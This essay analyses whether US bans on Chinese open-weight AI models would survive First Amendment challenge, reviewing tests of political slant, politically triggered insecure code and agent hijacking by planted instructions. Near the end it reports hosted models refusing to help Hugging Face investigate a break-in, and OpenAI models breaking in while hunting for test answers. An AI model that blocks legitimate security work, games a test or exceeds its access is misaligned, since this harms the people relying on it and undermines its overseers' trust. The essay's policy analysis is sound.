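One objection to a ban is that users can accept the risk for themselves, though this doesn't cover prompts about other people, as when a doctor pastes in a patient's notes. A better objection is that a ban for everyone restricts far more people than those whose data poses a danger. A Treasury official's prompts might interest Chinese intelligence, but a student's questions about Tang poetry almost certainly would not, and the government can already keep the app off official devices. Judge Beeler found that kind of mismatch in the WeChat case. The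 government could answer that it can't tell in advance whose data will matter, since today's student may be an official in ten years.

The interest is unrelated to content, because officials would worry just as much if every answer in the app were accurate and fair. It is the strongest of the six reasons for acting against the developer's own service, but it gives almost no support to restricting weights that run on American computers.

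### Slanted and censored answers

The main official evidence comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body. In September 2025, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones and found that the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives.

In a later test of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, CAISI found that the model agreed with an average of about 26% of party talking points when asked about them in Chinese and 7% in English, with minimal agreement in Spanish and Arabic. An American therefore gets a fairly ordinary model when asking in English but a heavily censored one when asking in Chinese. Those who ask in Chinese include many of the people for whom a foreign-made app is most useful, as the WeChat users showed.

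Models can also mislead by omission. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) tested whether models would help with 50 claims that are critical of China but factually grounded, such as that the Chinese military violently suppressed the Tiananmen Square protests. DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96% of harmless requests but only 18% of these. Compliance fell by 55 percentage points for the larger V4 Pro and by 64 for Kimi K3. Users can see a refusal, so it is less deceptive than a fluent answer that omits the massacre.

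Whether a US host removes the slant depends on the slant's source, and some of it comes from the developer's service. In the InfoOps test, Moonshot's own interface rejected 55 of 200 China-critical prompts with a content-filter error, but others can run the weights without that filter. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) put 100 China-sensitive questions to several models and found that DeepSeek-R1's answers differed from the others' in every category. The copy of R1 hosted by AWS showed no such difference. On 100 politically sensitive questions about the US, neither version stood out from the other models.

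Other researchers have found censorship in the weights themselves. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of answers about Taiwan's sovereignty, cites work by Naseh and colleagues showing that R1's censorship persists across languages and passes to smaller models trained on its outputs. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026), which compares models' internal workings, identified a feature associated with Chinese government positions in a DeepSeek model and another in a Qwen model. These results are hard to reconcile with the AWS finding, unless the host's settings changed how R1 answered. Most likely, training and filters both contribute, so moving a model to an American server removes some of the slant but not reliably all of it.

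None of this proves that the models change what Americans believe. The audit compared R1 mostly with Western models, so it measured how unusual R1's answers were rather than how wrong they were. American models also have slants. *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line* (Uren, 2025) discusses research on DeepSeek alongside the behaviour of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI.

The government's larger problem is legal, because it cannot describe this harm without referring to what the answers say, and a complaint that they favour Beijing is a complaint about viewpoint. In an April 2026 memo on copying AI models, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios warned that the practice could strip out guardrails meant to keep outputs "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking", according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). A court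 should be very reluctant to let officials decide which account of Taiwan's status is neutral and keep the others from adults who ask for them, even though many people would want a chatbot to be neutral and truth-seeking.

### Hidden flaws

A model can be politically bland and still be unsafe to use. It may write code that attackers can exploit, or follow an attacker's instructions while working for its owner. The committees' fifth finding is that Chinese models may have these weaknesses and that ordinary evaluations may miss them.

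The best-known evidence on code is *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), from the US security company CrowdStrike. Researchers gave 50 programming tasks to DeepSeek-R1 and varied an irrelevant detail about who the code was for. They ran each task five times with each of 121 variations, for a total of 30,250 prompts. They tested the published weights, so filters on DeepSeek's servers could not have affected the results. With no added detail, 19% of the programs had serious vulnerabilities, compared with 27.2% when the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet.

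That is a relative increase of more than 40%, but each variation produced at most 250 programs, so the difference is about 20 programs. The Tibet example is also one of 121 variations, and some were bound to look bad by chance. CrowdStrike did find statistically significant effects for several politically sensitive details, including mentions of Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China. Another AI model graded the code, and it identified vulnerable programs with 91% accuracy on a sample of 85 that a person had also scored. That is accurate enough to find a pattern but leaves some doubt about its exact size.

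The researchers thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had deliberately trained R1 to write bad code. They suggested that training the model to follow the party line had taught it to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with something negative, and that this affected its work on unrelated tasks. R1 also refused 45% of the requests to write code for Falun Gong. In some cases it wrote a full plan for the program in its reasoning, then gave a one-line apology.

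A second study would be more worrying if its results held up, because it involved a customer Congress cares about, the US government. In May 2026 the government contractor Booz Allen tested four Chinese models and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. According to Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder wrote code with 130% more vulnerabilities when told it was working for the US government. The number of vulnerabilities rose by 20% and 5% for two of the other Chinese models, did not change for Kimi K2.5, and fell by 18% for Claude.

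Booz Allen's *What’s in America’s Code? (Technical Appendix)* gives reasons to be cautious about the study's findings. The company ran 3,389 tests, but because of refusals it could score only 1,016 for vulnerabilities. The study used five models and 27 descriptions of the customer, so each combination had fewer than eight scored programs on average. The appendix also states that the Chinese models refused every China-related task in a set of paired requests, but its chart shows no model with an average refusal rate above 80%. Booz Allen sells AI testing to the government and used the study to call for a ban on Chinese models in government and critical infrastructure. But it also reported that it found no backdoors and had no proof that anyone had introduced the flaws deliberately.

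Pairing the requests was a good idea, however. In one pair, the researchers asked each model for a tool to detect Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state hacking group, and then for a similar tool to detect the Russian group Cozy Bear. A model that helps detect Cozy Bear but declines to help detect Volt Typhoon is following a political rule, and a power company defending itself against Chinese hackers would want to know that before relying on the model.

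The clearest result on agents comes from CAISI's 2025 evaluation. An attacker can plant instructions in a web page or email that an AI agent will read, hoping the agent will follow them instead of its user's. Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure DeepSeek model that CAISI tested, were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents built on leading American models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on login details. But R1-0528 is now an old model, and a court can't infer from this result how Kimi K3 would behave.

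*How the US seeks to sideline Chinese open-source AI* (Gao and Huang, 2026), published in the state-run *Global Times*, quotes researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences who call publishing security tests and "risk reports" a typical tactic for scaring companies away. They have a point about motive, since former White House adviser Dean Ball openly recommended creating fear and uncertainty about Chinese models. But bad motives don't make the measurements wrong, and because the weights are public, DeepSeek or anyone else could repeat CrowdStrike's test and publish a different result.

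The government's interest in protecting computers from bad code is unrelated to content, even when political words in a prompt cause the model to write flawed code. But that interest justifies much less than a ban. Someone who only reads Qwen's answers about history will never run its code, and American models also write vulnerable code. Requiring tests of any model before it writes software for a hospital would address the danger more directly than a rule based on the model's country of origin. Hidden flaws are still the government's most durable reason for restriction, because users download them along with the weights.

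### Dangerous capabilities open to anyone

The evidence on cyber capabilities has changed within months. In July 2026 CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute tested Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn 41 known vulnerabilities in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. According to their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3 scored 32%, ahead of the 24% for GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open model. K3 never achieved the most serious result, running arbitrary code on the target, which the best models achieved in about 20 of the 41 cases.

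The testers also gave K3 access to a simulated company network and told it to attack. The full attack had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average and finished once in ten attempts, while the most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps. The network had no defenders, and its designers had deliberately included a way in, so success there is little evidence that a model could break into a well-guarded network such as a bank's. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The testers had switched off the American models' usual safeguards to measure their maximum ability, but the public versions have them on.

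By September, the reassuring part of that result was out of date. The House Homeland Security Committee reports that an American developer found that Zhipu's newest open model could build complete cyber exploits by itself. The developer judged it comparable to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Clark (2026) had already reported in July, in *Import AI 465*, that the British institute found the gap between open and closed models on cyber tasks was shrinking.

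The committee also describes actual harm. In late September and early October, attackers breached several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions within days. Public reports attributed the breaches to someone using a Chinese-made, open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. A company that hosts a model can watch for such misuse and cut the user off. Nobody can do that when the model runs on a private machine, and people can remove the safeguards that came with it.

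A ban on American users would probably not help much. Whoever attacked the Korean banks was already breaking the law and could have downloaded the weights anywhere. IANS reports that the committees also found a Chinese military tender for a cyber training facility that required DeepSeek, and a US law would not affect that tender either. The people most likely to obey a ban are defenders, such as the Hugging Face staff who used GLM 5.2 to investigate a break-in. A narrower rule for US hosts makes more sense, because the largest models need expensive hardware and a criminal without it has to rent access.

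The government's interest in preventing hacking concerns a model's abilities rather than the views in its output, so a court would probably treat it as unrelated to the suppression of ideas. But a law based on that interest would apply to any open model above some level of ability. If Congress banned Zhipu's model and left an equally capable American one on the same website, a judge would have reason to doubt that hacking was the real concern.

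### Copying of American models

American officials accuse Chinese developers of building their models by distilling American ones. Anthropic said in February 2026 that Chinese laboratories had used 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to Lawfare. The same month, OpenAI sent the House Select Committee on China a memo accusing DeepSeek and others of using "sophisticated, multi-stage pipelines", according to Mahmood's testimony to the committee that April.

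The September advisory from the NSA, CISA and the FBI went further and listed which American models each of six companies had targeted. Moonshot alone allegedly used 18 of them, including Anthropic's Fable 5, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*. The agencies described distillation as the core of the companies' strategy. They also disputed the $5.6 million training cost that made DeepSeek famous, because it left out the cost of the distilled data, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. They did not accuse Beijing of directing the campaigns.

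China's embassy called the White House's accusations in April "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*. In September an embassy spokesman, Liu Chang, called the advisory a deliberate attack on China's AI development. None of the six companies answered The Next Web's questions. Large-scale distillation probably took place, because the accusations are detailed and several American companies and three agencies agree on them. However, most of the underlying logs are not public, and the companies that supplied the evidence compete with the accused.

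It is less clear whether the distillation was illegal. Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns* notes that the agencies accept distillation as a legitimate technique in AI research. They object to the scale and the deception. Copyright may not help the American companies, because the D.C. Circuit held in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025) that a copyrighted work needs a human author, which a chatbot's answer usually lacks. Their complaint would then have to rest on broken terms of service, fraudulent accounts or trade secrets. The American developers are also in a somewhat awkward position, since they are defending lawsuits from writers and artists over their own training data. Bot Mutiny reports that, according to a Forbes report the committees cite, American data-labelling firms earn about $500 million a year selling training data to Chinese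 laboratories.

Even if every accusation is true, the person with a copy of Qwen did nothing wrong. The closest precedent is *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001), in which someone illegally recorded a phone call about a teachers' pay dispute and a radio host broadcast the tape. The Supreme Court protected the host, who had taken no part in the recording, reasoning that the normal way to deter an illegal act is to punish whoever commits it. The government could distinguish the case because the Court stressed that the call concerned a public issue, which a model's parameters do not. But it would still have to explain why it was restricting millions of users to punish six companies it could sanction directly.

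The agencies also suggested that, without any ban, American providers could subtly worsen the answers they give to suspected distillers without telling them. The Next Web points out that any ordinary customer a provider wrongly suspects would also get worse answers and have no way to know.

Protecting companies from fraud is unrelated to content and is mostly a commercial interest. It becomes a security interest mainly because distillation may speed up Chinese AI development. Stopping Americans from using the finished models would do little to slow that development, especially when those users pay the developers nothing.

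### Economic dependence

The committees argue that Beijing is giving models away to make other countries rely on them. China's State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and researchers at a state academy wrote of combining cheap exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". Leading Chinese developers lose large sums and stay in business with help from state funds and subsidised computing. The committees see signs that the terms are already getting worse. New licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and in July Uren reported that Beijing was considering export restrictions that could cover open weights.

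CAISI's tests give mixed evidence that Chinese models are cheaper. In 2025 it found that an American model matched the best DeepSeek model for 35% less money on average. By April 2026, it found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper than the closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% less to 41% more (CAISI, 2026). It also put V4 about eight months behind the leading American models, whereas the benchmarks DeepSeek chose suggested about two. In a letter to DoorDash, the House committees acknowledged that Chinese models can offer competitive ability, lower costs and more room for customisation (House Select Committee on China, *House Committees Investigate DoorDash's Use of Chinese AI*, 2026).

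The comparison with Huawei is weaker than it looks, because a rural phone company needed Huawei for spare parts and software updates, while a downloaded model keeps working whatever its developer does next. A company using the model could lose access to the next version. That matters in a field where an eight-month-old model is noticeably behind, but it is a reason to switch suppliers, which DoorDash said it could do almost immediately for most of its uses. A US ban would also cut companies off from new versions immediately, which is the loss the committees fear Beijing may impose later.

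The committees' better argument is that if subsidised Chinese models take the whole market for cheap, adaptable AI, American developers may stop making such models, leaving users with no American alternative. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, made roughly this point to Smalley, describing China's approach as using state policy and capital to kill competition. Subsidising American open models would address the problem without taking anything away from users. Chinese industry experts quoted in the Global Times' *US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash* (2026) say that restrictions would raise costs for American companies and consumers. They have an obvious interest in opposing restrictions, but they are probably right about the costs.

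The interest in avoiding dependence on a foreign supplier is unrelated to what the models tell people. Of the security reasons, it also applies least to individual users. A power grid that ran on one foreign supplier's AI would be a national problem, but a person who lost access to the next Qwen model could use a different one.

### The reasons set against the routes

Only three of the six reasons still apply with much force when users run a copy of the model on their own machines. The copy keeps any slant from training and any hidden flaws, because both are in the weights, and dangerous capabilities become harder to control. Slant is the reason most clearly tied to content, so a government defending a ban on home use would do better to rely on the other two.

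| Reason | Developer's own service | US host | User's own machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data collection by the developer | Strong, since prompts go to China | Largely falls away, though the host may keep prompts | Largely falls away |
| Slanted answers | Strong, from both training and filters | Weaker, since the developer's filters go but slant from training can remain | Much the same as with a US host, though the user can retrain the model |
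| Hidden flaws | Remain, and the developer can add or fix them at any time | Remain, though the host can test for them | Remain, and the user has to find them |
| Dangerous capabilities | Present, but the developer can block misuse | Present, but the host can block misuse | Strongest, since nobody is watching and users can remove safeguards |
| Copying of American models | Moderate, since customers may be paying the developer | Weak where the developer earns nothing | Weak, since downloads are usually free |
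| Economic dependence | Strong for businesses, since the developer can cut them off | Limited mainly to future versions | Very weak, since the copy keeps working |

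## A ban on private use, taken through a lawsuit

No American court has ruled on a law that forbids people to download or run a foreign AI model. The closest decision on a total ban concerned a 2023 Montana law that would have stopped TikTok from operating anywhere in the state. Judge Donald Molloy blocked it that November, a month before it was due to take effect. He found that it probably violated the First Amendment even under intermediate scrutiny, and that it intruded on federal control of foreign affairs. Lawfare soon warned that the ruling might not help TikTok much, and it did not protect the company from PAFACA, which Congress passed in 2024.

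One user has sued over losing access to a model, but the case ended without a ruling. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to disable two American models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, and Anthropic switched them off for everyone, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called the order an unprecedented use of export controls because it targeted the mere use of a model. Legion LegalTech, an American company that built its platform on Fable 5, sued eleven days later. The claims listed in MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) concern export-control, emergency-powers and administrative law, not the First Amendment. Legion dropped the case after access returned,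 according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* from Spencer Fane, its law firm.

Anyone challenging a ban on Chinese models would therefore have to rely on cases about other subjects. A hypothetical lawsuit shows how much those cases would help.

### The law and its challenger

The terms of the imaginary law come from Senator Hawley's bill, the *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025*. He introduced it on 29 January 2025, nine days after DeepSeek released its R1 model. According to PolicyRisk, the bill was still in the Judiciary Committee as of August 2026. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027.

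The bill prohibits "the importation into the United States" of AI "technology or intellectual property developed or produced in the People's Republic of China". Anyone who wilfully broke that rule would face the penalties for export-control crimes, which go up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. But the bill does not mention use, so someone who already had a copy of Qwen, or who downloaded one from an American server, could argue that they had imported nothing. The imaginary law therefore also forbids Americans to download or use such technology.

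The bill's definitions are broad. "Artificial intelligence" includes any software that uses computation to "make or aid decisions". *The Hawley Act Threatens AI Innovation* (Gupta and Reddie, 2025) points out that this covers all software, and that Chinese engineers have contributed code to PyTorch and NumPy, which most AI developers use. "Intellectual property" includes any copyrighted work that could contribute to AI capabilities, so the bill as written would ban importing a Chinese research paper on machine learning.

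The challenger is a political scientist and American citizen who pays for her own equipment. She downloads each new version of Qwen that her desktop computer can run, asks it the same questions about Taiwan and the 1989 Tiananmen protests, and publishes how the answers change. She also uses it to summarise Chinese newspapers. She sues before the law takes effect.

### Whether she can sue

A federal court will hear her case only if she has standing, which means an injury that the government caused and a ruling could remedy. The government would cite the Supreme Court's *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), in which two states and five social media users accused federal officials of pressing platforms to remove posts, mainly about COVID-19. The plaintiffs also claimed a right to hear the people whose posts the platforms removed. The Court ruled 6–3 that they lacked standing and called the right-to-listen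 theory "startlingly broad". It said a listener needs "a concrete, specific connection to the speaker". EFF thinks the decision narrows the right because a listener must at least point to specific acts of censorship that caused harm.

The government could say that Qwen is not a speaker and that Alibaba, which published the weights for the whole world, has no connection with this woman. She could reply that the Virginia drug buyers, one of the Court's two examples of listeners who qualified, had no tie to any particular pharmacist. She can also name the model, the version and the questions she wants to ask, whereas the *Murthy* plaintiffs could not identify any removed post whose loss had harmed them as readers.

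She probably doesn't have to win that argument. The *Murthy* plaintiffs complained about what had happened to other people's posts, but she could go to prison under this law. Courts normally let people challenge a law that forbids what they plan to do if they face a credible threat of prosecution. thezvi's *The Once And Future Fable #5* reports that Dean Ball has asked who outside the AI laboratories has standing to bring First Amendment suits over AI. If Congress bans use itself, any user with a credible fear of prosecution has standing.

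Her position would be much worse if Congress copied PAFACA and bound only suppliers. She would have to show that a court order would bring Qwen back, and AWS or Hugging Face might still choose not to offer it, to avoid trouble. The *Murthy* plaintiffs failed partly because the platforms could keep their policies even if officials stopped pressing them. A supplier would then be the safer plaintiff. As AEI notes, judges in *Garcia* and in a Florida case about social media let technology businesses, or their trade associations, assert their users' right to receive speech.

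### Speech, commerce or conduct

The government would next argue that the law regulates a dangerous product, not speech. It would rely on *Arcara v. Cloud Books*, where New York had closed a bookshop because of prostitution, which is not expressive. On this view, Qwen is software that can write malware or pay invoices, and the law affects its essays about Taiwan only incidentally, as the closure affected the shop's books. *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024) supports part of this argument, since it argues that weights work mainly as instructions to a machine.

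But under *Arcara* the First Amendment applies if expressive activity drew the penalty, and the political scientist would break this law by typing a question and reading the reply.

*Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011) helps her more. Vermont had barred pharmacies from selling a doctor's prescribing records for marketing, and drug companies from using them to market their products, unless the doctor agreed. The state argued that the records were a commodity, but the Court struck the law down six to three, with Justice Anthony Kennedy writing that creating and passing on information is speech. If prescription data may be speech, it is harder to dismiss a paragraph of Chinese history as a machine's by-product. The government's best answer is that a person can read a prescription record, whereas the weights it wants to ban mean nothing until a computer runs them.

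Scholars disagree about whether model weights are speech. Another article in Lawfare argues that language models are models of expression and so have a good claim to be "pure speech". Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks the question is open but that any licensing scheme should include First Amendment protections anyway. The political scientist does not need to settle the question, because her claim rests on the outputs.

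This step depends on whether the judge sees the plaintiff as running software or as reading. She can improve her chances by asking the court to block the law only for people who use a model as she does. If she challenged the whole law, *Moody v. NetChoice* would require her to show that its unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh its constitutional ones, which is hard to show for a law that also covers software for paying invoices.

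### Content and the level of scrutiny

A law that bans models based on where they were made looks content-neutral, because it would ban Qwen even if Qwen condemned Beijing in every answer. The Supreme Court's TikTok opinion relied on similar reasoning. Hawley's stated aims were also neutral. *Hawley Introduces Legislation to Decouple American AI Development from Communist China*, from his office, emphasised American economic superiority and called DeepSeek "data-harvesting".

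The political scientist would probably find members of Congress who had talked about propaganda instead. *United States v. O'Brien* limits how much that would help. David O'Brien burned his draft card in 1966 and argued that Congress had banned destroying the cards in order to silence protesters. The Court held that legislators' statements about an otherwise valid law were not grounds for striking it down. In *Sorrell*, however, Vermont had written its hostility to drug marketing into the statute. The legislature complained in its findings that the marketing often conflicted with the state's goals and made the market for ideas about medicines one-sided, and Kennedy quoted those findings against the state. Enacted findings are therefore much stronger evidence of a law's purpose than legislators' speeches.

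Hawley's definition of intellectual property gives her a better argument because it makes the ban depend on content. An American could import a Chinese essay on tea but not a Chinese paper on training language models, and an official would have to read both to tell which was illegal. But a court could strike the words about intellectual property and leave the ban on models in place.

What remained would probably face intermediate scrutiny, and she could still win at that level. In *McCullen v. Coakley*, the Court said the government must show that measures restricting much less speech would fail, not just that its chosen restriction is easier to enforce.

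### How much a judge should defer

In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project*, Americans wanted to teach the Kurdistan Workers' Party, which the US lists as a terrorist group, how to use international law and petition the United Nations. The government asked the Court to apply the *O'Brien* test. The Court applied a stricter test but still upheld the law barring this training, by six votes to three. It accepted the government's prediction that even peaceful training would free up the group's resources for violence and make the group look respectable.

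Government lawyers could argue that if judges defer that much under a strict test, they should defer at least as much under a milder one. Congress does not have to wait until a hidden flaw in Qwen causes damage before it acts.

The political scientist can reply that the Court stressed that the law covered only speech directed by the terrorist group or coordinated with it, and left Americans free to say whatever they liked independently. She works alone and pays Alibaba nothing. The Court also said that judges must still do their job when a case raises security concerns.

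A recent case gives her some encouragement. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, and EFF says it did so to punish the company for publicly refusing to let it use Anthropic's models for fully autonomous weapons and domestic spying. Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the label, and at a hearing in July 2026 she called the government's position "really troubling", according to Fortune (2026). But Anthropic is an American company alleging retaliation, so the case mainly shows that a judge may examine the reasons for a security label when there is evidence of another motive. Techdirt's *The Corrupt, Xenophobic Hysteria Behind The ‘TikTok Ban’ Will Soon Be Mirrored* (2026) predicts that officials will use security as a pretext against Chinese AI too, but a court would want evidence that they had done so.

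How much the judge defers would depend mostly on the record. PAFACA had a long one, whereas Hawley's bill contains no findings. If federal testers had examined current versions of Qwen and explained how a flaw in a copy run at home could endanger other people, the judge would be reluctant to second-guess them. China's status as an adversary would deserve much less weight on its own, because it doesn't connect her desktop computer to any harm.

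### Whether other models are good enough

The government would say that she has plenty of other models to choose from. Google's Gemma 4, OpenAI's gpt-oss and the latest models from the French company Mistral all come with a permissive open licence, according to AI Central's *What “Open-Weight AI” Means*. This is a good point for someone who wants help with a letter or a spreadsheet and wants to keep the data at home, and a fairly good one for her newspaper summaries.

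It doesn't work for her main project. In *City of Ladue v. Gilleo* (1994), a Missouri suburb had stopped Margaret Gilleo from putting a small sign against the Gulf War in her window. The city suggested leaflets, letters and phone calls instead. The Court unanimously held that nothing adequately replaced a sign at a person's own home, partly because the location shows who is speaking. The source also matters to someone who studies Chinese models, because even an accurate description of the Tiananmen protests from Gemma would not show her how Qwen describes them.

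Some users want a Chinese model because it does a job better or more cheaply. According to Lawfare, Hugging Face used GLM 5.2 to investigate the break-in it suffered and did in hours what would usually take days. A ban can therefore deprive users of a useful tool, although an open model from Google or Mistral might have done the job too. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored near the top of industry benchmarks at a far lower price than comparable American models. But with 2.8 trillion parameters, it is too large to run on an ordinary computer.

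Whether substitutes are adequate depends on whether the user wants a tool or this particular source. Most people want a tool, and a court might well find the burden on them tolerable but still rule for the political scientist.

### Copies already in circulation

The challenger could argue that a ban cannot stop criminals from using Qwen, because copies of the weights are already all over the world, and that it therefore does not materially help anyone and fails even intermediate scrutiny. She could quote the Commerce Department, which, as *The Open Weight Paradox* recounts, left published weights out of its January 2025 export controls after finding that their benefits outweighed their risks. The department abandoned those controls a few months later, and the finding was about exports, but the government would still find it awkward to explain.

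The government could reasonably answer that a law does not have to work perfectly, and that most large companies would obey this one. When a trial judge barred a website from posting the DVD-unlocking program in 2000, he did not accept that the copies already all over the internet were a reason to allow more. The government could even argue that if rules for suppliers fail because copies leak, Congress may have to ban use directly.

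That last argument is weaker than it seems. Determined users would get around a ban on supply, but they would also get around a ban on use, because officials cannot see what someone runs offline without searching the computer. NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an industry letter from July 2026, concedes that modified versions of a model are hard to trace, but argues against prohibition because defenders need capable models too.

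Ease of copying therefore greatly weakens the argument that banning American users would keep hacking tools from criminals. It only slightly weakens the argument that hidden flaws endanger users and the people they deal with, since every law-abiding person who deleted Qwen would remove one risky installation.

### Narrower measures

Even if the danger is real, the government has to explain why it could not use a less drastic measure. Just Security proposes testing every sufficiently capable model, wherever it comes from, for risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control, and keeping models that fail out of the US market. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) describes existing licensing systems that Congress could adapt, including those for aircraft and medicines. Such a scheme would also face the prior restraint objection, but it would leave models that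 passed available, and it would restrict models based on what they can do rather than where their makers live.

The government might reply that testing can't show that a model is safe. Fortune reports that in the Anthropic case, the government's lawyers argued that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Defense Department could not evaluate them. This is partly true, because testers do miss rare behaviour. But the lawyers were talking about Claude, an American model, and if opacity were enough to justify a ban, Congress would have to ban American models too.

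If the worry is the copying of American models, the government can pursue the people who did it. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026) points out that officials allege fraudulent access to American services and chip smuggling, and that publishing weights is neither. Just Security suggests that injured companies ask the International Trade Commission, which can block imports that infringe intellectual property, to exclude the models. But in *ClearCorrect v. ITC* (2015), a federal appeals court held that the commission has power only over physical goods. That case involved digital models of patients' teeth transmitted from Pakistan, and a downloaded file of weights looks much the same, so American companies would have to sue in the ordinary courts.

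An exemption for research would be enough for the political scientist. But Congress could not safely make her apply for it, because she would then have to tell the government what she wanted to read, as the addressees in Lamont had to. Congress could avoid this by exempting anyone who only reads a model's answers and does not let the model run code or control other software. The government could still address most of the danger from hidden flaws.

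Congress could ban the risky uses and leave reading alone, so a law that bans both restricts much more speech than it needs to. That would probably decide the case. The plaintiff should win on her own claim, provided the court treats the outputs as speech. A company that runs Qwen's code on its servers would have a much weaker case against the same law.

### If Congress banned only the developer's app

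Suppose the law forbids Americans to use DeepSeek's own app and website but does not restrict the model's weights. According to a January 2025 post on The Volokh Conspiracy, such a ban would be easier to defend than the TikTok law, mainly because people type confidential information into chatbots and DeepSeek's users have a weaker speech claim. The post's other objections were that users could be blackmailed, that a lawyer who pastes in a client's documents may destroy their legal confidentiality, and that the answers favour Beijing.

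The argument about confidential data is right and, after the TikTok ruling, probably enough to uphold the ban. The argument about slant would hurt the government's case, because if Congress cited pro-Beijing answers as a reason for the ban, it would invite strict scrutiny of a law that could otherwise survive.

In *Brief of the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University*, Jaffer, Krishnan and colleagues (2024) told the Supreme Court that the TikTok law restricted Americans' right to receive ideas, information and media from abroad. People who only watch or read have that right as much as people who post. The Court upheld the law without rejecting that point.

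The political scientist would probably lose this version of the case. She could still run her questions on DeepSeek's published weights, on her own machine or through AWS, but she would lose the chance to study the filters that exist only in the app. Offering to use a spare laptop with nothing personal on it would not help. Under *Ward v. Rock Against Racism*, a court applying intermediate scrutiny asks whether a rule suits the overall problem, not whether it is necessary for one careful person.

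### If Congress aimed at propaganda

Suppose instead that Congress banned only models that "promote the positions of the Chinese Communist Party". This is the law she would beat most easily, because it bans models for the viewpoint they express, even though it might make far fewer models illegal and would let her keep any that gave the approved answers. In *Iancu v. Brunetti* (2019), the Court found that a ban on registering "immoral" or "scandalous" trademarks depended on viewpoint, and struck it down without weighing the government's reasons.

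The government's best argument, which the D.C. Circuit accepted for TikTok, is that it objects to hidden influence, not to opinions. But the political scientist knows what she is reading, and a label would inform users who don't. The law would also require officials to question each model about Taiwan and judge its answers, much as customs officers once read the *Peking Review*. Alibaba could make Qwen legal again by retraining it to agree with Washington, and it would be odd for an American court protecting free speech to encourage that.

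Congress's lawyers would anticipate this and advise members to ban every Chinese model, regardless of its outputs about Taiwan. That law would take more away from users, but it would have a better chance of surviving in court.

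## When an American model refuses to answer

Americans would lose more from a ban on Chinese models if American models refused to do the same work. Hugging Face met such refusals in July 2026 when investigating the break-in to its systems, and then used the Chinese model GLM-5.2. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the safeguards on leading hosted models blocked the attacker's logs because they could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out.

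Hugging Face did not name the models that refused. Fortune (2026) reports that it tried one model, made by a leading American company, while *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, identifies two, Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. The attack also came from American models. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026), OpenAI's models broke in while looking for the answers to tests that OpenAI's staff had set them.

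Hugging Face said that its experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. It advised other companies to have a capable model ready on their own hardware before an attack. It did not suggest that anyone had violated its rights, and nobody had if the providers adopted their safeguards voluntarily. A user's legal position changes if officials pressed the company to block the request or a law required it to.

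### A company's own choice

If Anthropic decides on its own that Claude won't analyse attack code, a customer has no First Amendment claim, however important Claude has become. The producers in *Manhattan Community Access v. Halleck* argued that running public access television was a public function. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, writing for a majority of five, replied that a function counts as public only if government has traditionally and exclusively performed it, and private bodies have always provided places for people to speak. Government has never been the only one answering questions either. Even the four dissenters relied on New York City having secured the channels for the public and then chosen the non-profit to run them, which no city has done with a chatbot.

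A state might instead pass a law requiring models to answer all lawful questions. Florida and Texas tried something similar with social media when they limited platforms' power to remove posts. In *Moody v. NetChoice*, the Supreme Court sent both cases back for further analysis. But Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the majority that a platform engages in expression when it selects and arranges posts under its own standards, and that a state may not override those choices to produce a better balance of views. An AI company could make the same argument about what its model will and won't write. Its argument might be stronger than a platform's, because Claude's answers appear under Claude's name, whereas Facebook mostly carries other people's words.

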